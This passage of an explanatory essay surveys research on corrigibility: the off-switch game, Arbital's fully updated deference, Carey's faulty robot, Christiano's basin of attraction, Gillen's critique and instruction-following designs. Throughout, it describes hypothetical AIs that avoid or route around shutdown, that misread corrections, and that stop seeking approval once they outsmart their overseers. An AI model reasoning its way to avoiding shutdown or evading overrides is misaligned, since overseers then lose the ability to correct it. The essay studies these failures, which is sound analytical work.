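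## Whether the principal can correct a misreading

The care home's assistant could ask the managers about the cake instead of guessing what they meant. An optimiser can likewise defer on any doubtful plan, letting the principal approve, stop or correct it instead of acting on its own estimate of what they want. This seems to avoid misreadings, because the optimiser doesn't need the right reading if somebody who has it makes the decision. But the optimiser needs a reason to defer, and that reason must still hold when the optimiser is mistaken.

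### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that aims to benefit a human has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, take an action without letting the human intervene, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is whatever the action is worth to the human, or 0 if the action doesn't happen. Only the human knows what the action is worth.

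Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, it gets +10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 6. The table adds cases where the robot is more confident or the human sometimes makes the wrong choice.

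| Robot's probability of +10 | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | −2 | 6 | Waits |
| 0.60 | 5% | −2 | 5.3 | Waits |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Waits |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9.7 | 9.8 | Waits |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.7 | 9.4 | Acts |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the decision of a human who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision and loses nothing by waiting. But a robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for a human who might be wrong.

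Suppose the robot in the last row is mistaken, and the real probability of +10 is still 0.6. It acts because it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.4 from waiting. In fact, acting is worth −2 on average, and waiting would have been worth 5.3 even with a human who errs one time in twenty. With this human, the robot would have waited if its confidence had been below about 97.4%.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. But an overconfident optimiser would also treat its task as clear and its principal as a poor judge.

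For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula:

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that the human overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much more likely, on average, the human becomes to allow the action as its value rises. If the human's choice doesn't depend on the action's value, responsiveness is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to a random bolt of lightning. Tom's optimiser, which put his complaints down to bad moods, would treat his attempt to switch it off as similarly random.

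Making the robot unsure of everything doesn't solve this, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking about actions it could safely have taken. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that has little reason to let the human switch it off and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

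### Learning until there is no reason to defer

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would tend to do this.

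In Arbital's example, an AI considers three possible goals equally likely and believes that its programmers will tend to pursue the right one. It begins to favour one goal and acts on it, then sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that this goal is wrong, which leaves the other two. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Expected score by the right goal |
|---|---|
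| Compromise between the two remaining goals | 40 |
| Shut down and let the programmers pursue the right goal | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 95 |

If the AI could only compromise between the goals or shut down, it would shut down. It is better than the programmers at pursuing any particular goal, but they would pursue the right one. (This assumes the goals are hard to satisfy together. If the choice were between paperclips and staples, filling half the universe with each would probably beat anything the programmers did.) But if the AI can learn which goal is right, the programmers lose their advantage. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, before it has learned anything.

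The AI is willing to shut down only because it believes that people behave differently depending on which goal is right, so it can learn about the goal by watching them. If a designer persuades it that it cannot learn any more this way, it will have no reason to defer to humans. It will eventually take the average of the remaining goals and pursue that as if it were a fixed goal.

Losing the reason to defer does no harm if the AI has learned the right goal. Arbital's concern is that nobody knows how to specify a starting set of possible goals that would reliably lead the AI to the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. It might ask about the colour, but it has no doubts about the paperclips.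 If programmers tried to widen its doubts, it would resist as if they were changing a fixed goal.

Some people think Arbital relies too heavily on deference. A commenter under Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), where "corrigibility" means openness to correction, argued that no rational agent would let people change its mind for ever without concluding that they were confused or lying. The commenter added that a good Bayesian would always respond to a strong enough surprise. Suppose it was sure that people were content, but they then tried to shut it down in evident fear. It might calculate that the chance of this was one in a billion. It should then suspect that its list of explanations didn't include the true one, and look for new ones.

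This is a good defence when the misreading makes the correction surprising. George's optimiser, for example, could have noticed that twenty refusals in a row were very unlikely under either of its explanations. But Tom's optimiser can already explain complaints, so another one doesn't surprise it. Gillen replied that the design errors that matter are those an AI would keep after examining itself, and that its ability to correct other errors doesn't protect against these.

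Programmers want an AI that thinks its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has taken every warning into account. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which you must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. Similarly, an AI might conclude that any goal it settled on would be mistaken, and that shutting down was the only exception. Arbital offers this as a research idea, and it isn't clear that any decision theory yields the required reasoning.

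### An off switch for a faulty machine

An off switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested whether uncertainty about the goal still makes a robot obey when its programmers have made an error. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which a robot learns a human's goal.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. Only the human knows which value the risky path has, and the human can tell the robot which path to take. In 10% of cases, the programmers have written a minus sign as a plus, so the robot calculates that the bad outcome is worth +54. It then prefers the risky path either way, so learning more from the human makes no difference.

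The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most (0.5 × 2) + (0.45 × 1) = 1.45, so the human loses on average. Carey then added safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order that the robot may disobey | Ignores it | Negative |
| A shutdown order that overrides the robot | Stops | 0.9 |
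| The same override, but the robot can avoid the place where it works | Goes round it | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the fault | 0 |
| Compensation for whatever the robot loses by shutting down | Stops if going round costs it a little, goes round if that gains it a little | Positive or negative |

The override works because it doesn't depend on the robot's idea of what is valuable. The human orders the safe path and then a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky path and is stopped by the override, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot still has a reason to avoid the override. In the last row, whether it does so may depend on something as minor as whether it can reuse the switch's parts.

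Carey's worked examples all use the sign error. He says that small changes to them would produce the same problem with a wrong prior (the robot's starting probabilities), and that wrong discount rates can cause related problems. The examples don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that the theorem about the off-switch game gives no protection against them, since it assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. It should work even if the rest of the system is wrong, and the system should have no reason to remove it and some small reason to keep it. He thinks such a system could be described but does not describe one.

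Tom's sister has a switch for the hospital's calls, which is something like Carey's override. The switch lets her correct one consequence of the misreading without the optimiser's agreement. To correct the misreading itself, she or Tom has to tell the optimiser something, and the optimiser has to understand it.

### When the correction is misread too

Suppose Tom finds out about the blocked calls while his optimiser is reading him the news, and shouts, "Stop that!" He means that it should stop blocking the hospital. An optimiser with the spoken reading asks him to confirm that it should stop reading the news, and he says, "Yes, stop!" It stops reading, which by its own standard obeys the correction, and blocks the hospital again that night.

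Carey gives a more technical example, based on other researchers' proposal for detecting a faulty model. The robot obeys the human for a trial period while trying to predict what the human will choose. It then acts on its own if its predictions were accurate and keeps deferring if they were poor. The test fails if the robot cannot tell two actions apart. Suppose the human always chooses the better action, but the robot records both actions under one name and always performs the worse one when it acts by itself. It predicts the name correctly every time, passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore orders to shut down while believing that it predicts the human perfectly.

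Even a correction that the optimiser understands can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for robots that treat a person's actions simply as the best way to reach a goal. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal, seeing one of these actions can't make the robot certain of the true goal, however reliably the person acts. Suppose Tom's only sensible response is to stop the optimiser if he wants the hospital's calls, but stopping it and asking for a list of blocked calls are equally sensible if he only wants the list. An optimiser that began with even odds on the two goals would put the probability that he wants the calls at two-thirds after he stops it. That may not be enough to act on, so it should ask what he meant.

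The optimiser could try to predict Tom's objections instead of asking him for them. Paul Christiano had argued that a system which predicts its user's answers would be about as safe as one that asks for them, provided its predictions were not obviously and badly wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that a prediction can be reasonable and still look absurd to the user. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI sensibly predicts "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls, so the human sees an obvious blunder. Yudkowsky considered such cases the reason for keeping people involved.

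He added a lesser caveat that small errors can add up. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of raising a crucial objection in each round of questions. Over 100 rounds, the user has about a 63% chance of raising it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A system that fills in the most likely answer each time will predict no objection in every round, so the objection will never come up. Christiano's proposal therefore needs a system that predicts rare objections accurately, as well as typical answers.

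### A basin of attraction

Christiano was more optimistic about building an optimiser that seeks correction. In his comment on Arbital, he preferred a system that defers to human judgement about its basic assumptions, because the techniques it needs already seem necessary for deferring to people about their values. Such a system would treat its first assumptions as provisional and might adopt those that people would endorse on reflection. But if it defers to judgements that nobody has made, it has to predict them, so it can be wrong about Yudkowsky's tenth barrel.

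Christiano developed the argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He imagines one that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to turn it off. It turns off because the overseer wants it to, not because it has calculated that the overseer knows more.

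This partly answers the argument about fully updated deference. In the table of the AI's three options, avoiding shutdown scored 95 and shutting down scored 70. If people would hate an AI that avoided shutdown, and the AI's possible goals all include a penalty of 30 for this, avoiding shutdown scores only 65. Christiano thinks this is easy to get right, because a system doesn't need a very accurate model of people to infer that they want it to turn off when they press the button, or that they don't want it to lie to them.

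He then argues that small errors in such a system would shrink. A system that knows only roughly what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like it to improve, so it will prefer to build successors closer to the overseer's preferences. He calls the result a "broad basin of attraction" and compares such systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

Of Tom's four readings, the delayed one lies in the basin, because an optimiser that starts with it ends with the intended one. The spoken and persuaded readings lie outside, because an optimiser that starts with either one keeps it. Christiano's argument explains why a reading that keeps the overseer's wish for improvement tends to improve, but it doesn't show that most of the mistakes developers are likely to make will keep that wish.

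Christiano also acknowledged that a system and its overseer become adversaries if the system accepts correction only as a means to the overseer's long-term values and has those values slightly wrong. He thought the same could happen in the cooperative game, because its model of people will inevitably contain errors. A system that learns to be corrigible may also fail in situations unlike those it learned from, and he did not think learned corrigibility could protect against this.

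Gillen builds his criticism on that last difficulty. Engineers who rely on the basin build a system, look for faults, correct them and repeat. He compares them to people who must build a cargo ship that will last ten years at sea, but can test it only on a lake. They will soon find leaks, but they must use what they know about waves and materials to predict what storms and salt water will do to rusted bolts. Gillen says that AI developers have no equivalent theory. The easiest way to remove a fault is to train the system on examples of it, but afterwards nobody can tell whether the cause has gone or the system has only learned to pass the test.

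His equivalent of the ocean is an AI that has worked on many large research projects, learned from them and helped to redesign itself. One of his examples is an AI that seeks approval from an imagined overseer, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It might behave well while people know more than it does, but once it knows more than they do, it stops seeking approval. No test before that point would show the fault, because the AI would still be consulting the overseer.

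One commenter pointed out that an AI that was still mostly corrigible might notice the change and warn people. Another observed that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with growing doubts. Gillen accepted both points for gradual changes and agreed that people might catch some of them, as a pastor sometimes persuades a doubting believer to keep their faith. But he thought that many changes would be sudden, because people who notice that they don't endorse one of their habits rarely stay unsure about it for long.

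Gillen concludes that this kind of repeated correction is nearly certain to fail. He reached this view by trying to imagine designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong, then judging how likely each one seems. He admits that this method could exaggerate the risk, since people using it have a reason to invent implausible faults. He also grants that better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve the odds somewhat. He considers experiments in which current language models resist shutdown weak analogies at best for the later problems, so they don't settle the matter for him.

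Gillen argues more convincingly that the basin is no guarantee than that failure is nearly certain. If many faults stay hidden until deployment, corrections that work in testing are weak evidence that later ones will work, and neither Gillen nor Christiano has a way to count those faults.

### Feedback on how to interpret feedback

If an optimiser may misinterpret corrections, people could also correct the way it interprets them. Abram Demski's proposal, "learning normativity", lets people give feedback on every part of this process, including how the system learns from feedback. He treats all feedback as open to revision, since people make mistakes too. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he says that people can have systematic biases, and that untangling these requires feedback the system can reinterpret later.

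George and his shopping show what this would involve. His optimiser heard "Don't trouble yourself" twenty times and became almost certain that he wanted to be left alone. His daughter might correct it at several levels:

| Level | What she tells the optimiser | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| What George wants | "He'd like you to carry the bags." | Its estimate of this one wish |
| What his words mean | "He always says that, whatever he wants." | Its interpretation of every refusal he has given |
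| How to learn what words mean | "Find out what someone of his age considers polite before you count refusals." | Its method for George and for other people |

Her second remark shows why feedback has to be open to reinterpretation. George's refusals had raised the odds that he wanted to be left alone to about 3,300 to 1. If he refuses regardless of what he wants, his refusals are no evidence either way, and the odds should return to even. The optimiser can make this change only if it kept a record of the refusals. If it kept only its conclusion, she would have to overcome those odds with new evidence.

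Demski also wants people to be able to call a way of thinking bad without showing that it leads to bad results. Tom's sister could then object to the persuaded reading because the optimiser itself produced Tom's agreement, even if he seemed perfectly happy about it. To judge this, she would need to see the whole history of the thought, from the optimiser's first attempt to persuade him to its conclusion that he had agreed.

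Demski wants feedback to apply to the whole process, because the easiest design, a separate part that supervises the rest of the system, would leave that part unsupervised. People can't approve every thought by hand, so the system has to generalise from the judgements they do give. For example, it might learn from Tom's sister to distrust any agreement that it has argued somebody into.

This would help with a misreading that affects only some levels, as George's case shows. An optimiser with the spoken reading is harder to correct because it uses that reading at every level, even for comments about how to interpret comments. The system therefore needs at least one way of receiving feedback that works from the start. People may also give poor feedback at the higher levels. George's daughter knows what her father means by a polite refusal, but she may have no useful opinion on how a machine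 should learn about politeness in general.

### Checking before acting

A simpler rule would be to work out what the principal means and then check before acting. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, calls this "do what I mean and check". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with general abilities at roughly the human level or above.) The system would try to follow instructions as the principal meant them, including instructions to stop, rather than try to learn everything the principal wants.

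Herd compares it to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a report, the employee repeats back what the report will cover, what sources it will use and when it will be ready. Even when sure that the boss needs a holiday, the employee doesn't cancel a month of appointments without asking. If the boss wants a European division, the employee presents several plans before spending the budget, because each would close off different opportunities.

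This rule suits FAWS's case of the wisher who has no view on a question. The optimiser can describe the options and let the actual wisher decide, so it doesn't have to invent a view for them or choose which informed version of them to consult. The description may still affect the answer. Herd also recommends asking the system in advance how it would interpret various commands, so that people can find some misreadings before they matter.

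Herd lists several ways the goal itself could go wrong. A system that took "follow instructions" to an extreme might kill you after your first instruction so that you couldn't interrupt it, or take over the world to be ready for anything you might ask. Wanting to follow your future instructions also conflicts with shutting down when you tell it to. Herd hopes that people can discover and correct such problems while the system is still fairly weak, which requires its abilities to grow slowly. The writer of a comment under Gillen's post, evidently Herd, now agrees that there "really isn't much of a basin", but still expects some help from systems at roughly the human level.

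Herd's employee asks at the right moments because the employee can tell what might be unclear. George's optimiser was 99.97% sure of its misreading, so it would have seen no reason to ask. It would be safer to require the optimiser to check every consequential plan with the principal, however confident it is. But the optimiser would still have to decide which plans are consequential, and under the spoken reading, blocking a call from the hospital may look like routine obedience. The language models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested on incomplete requests also rarely asked questions unless told to.

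Checking takes time, which the principal may not have. If your mother is in a burning building, you can't compare twelve rescue plans, and the Outcome Pump's Regret Button didn't help a user who couldn't reach it in time. An optimiser could ask some questions in advance, such as which injuries your mother would risk to get out alive, but only if somebody expected a fire.

The principal must also be able to judge the plan. In the off-switch game, suppose that the human can't tell whether the action is worth +10 or −20 and decides by tossing a coin. With the original probabilities, waiting is worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than dropping the plan. A principal who judges most plans well can still be guessing about an unfamiliar one. An optimiser that relied on the principal's average error rate would miss this and defer to the guess.

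Principals may also stop checking the system's plans, a risk Arbital warns about with systems that are right 99% of the time. Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort, that a serious mistake is as bad as losing 1,000 units, and that a careful user catches nine mistakes in ten. If the system makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 100, each check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9 units on average, so checking is well worth the effort. If it makes one in 100 million, a check saves almost nothing. The two systems would be hard to tell apart in everyday use, because someone who made twenty requests of each would most likely see no serious mistakes from either.

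Arbital calls the dangerous stretch between them the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". In this invented example, improving the system makes the results worse:

| System | Plans with a serious mistake | Mistakes the user catches | Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 5% | 90% | 5 |
| Newer | 1% | 20% | 8 |

The newer system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its user has grown used to approving whatever it proposes. Tests of the system alone would show a clear improvement. To find the problem, developers would have to test the system and its user together, after the user has had months of good results.
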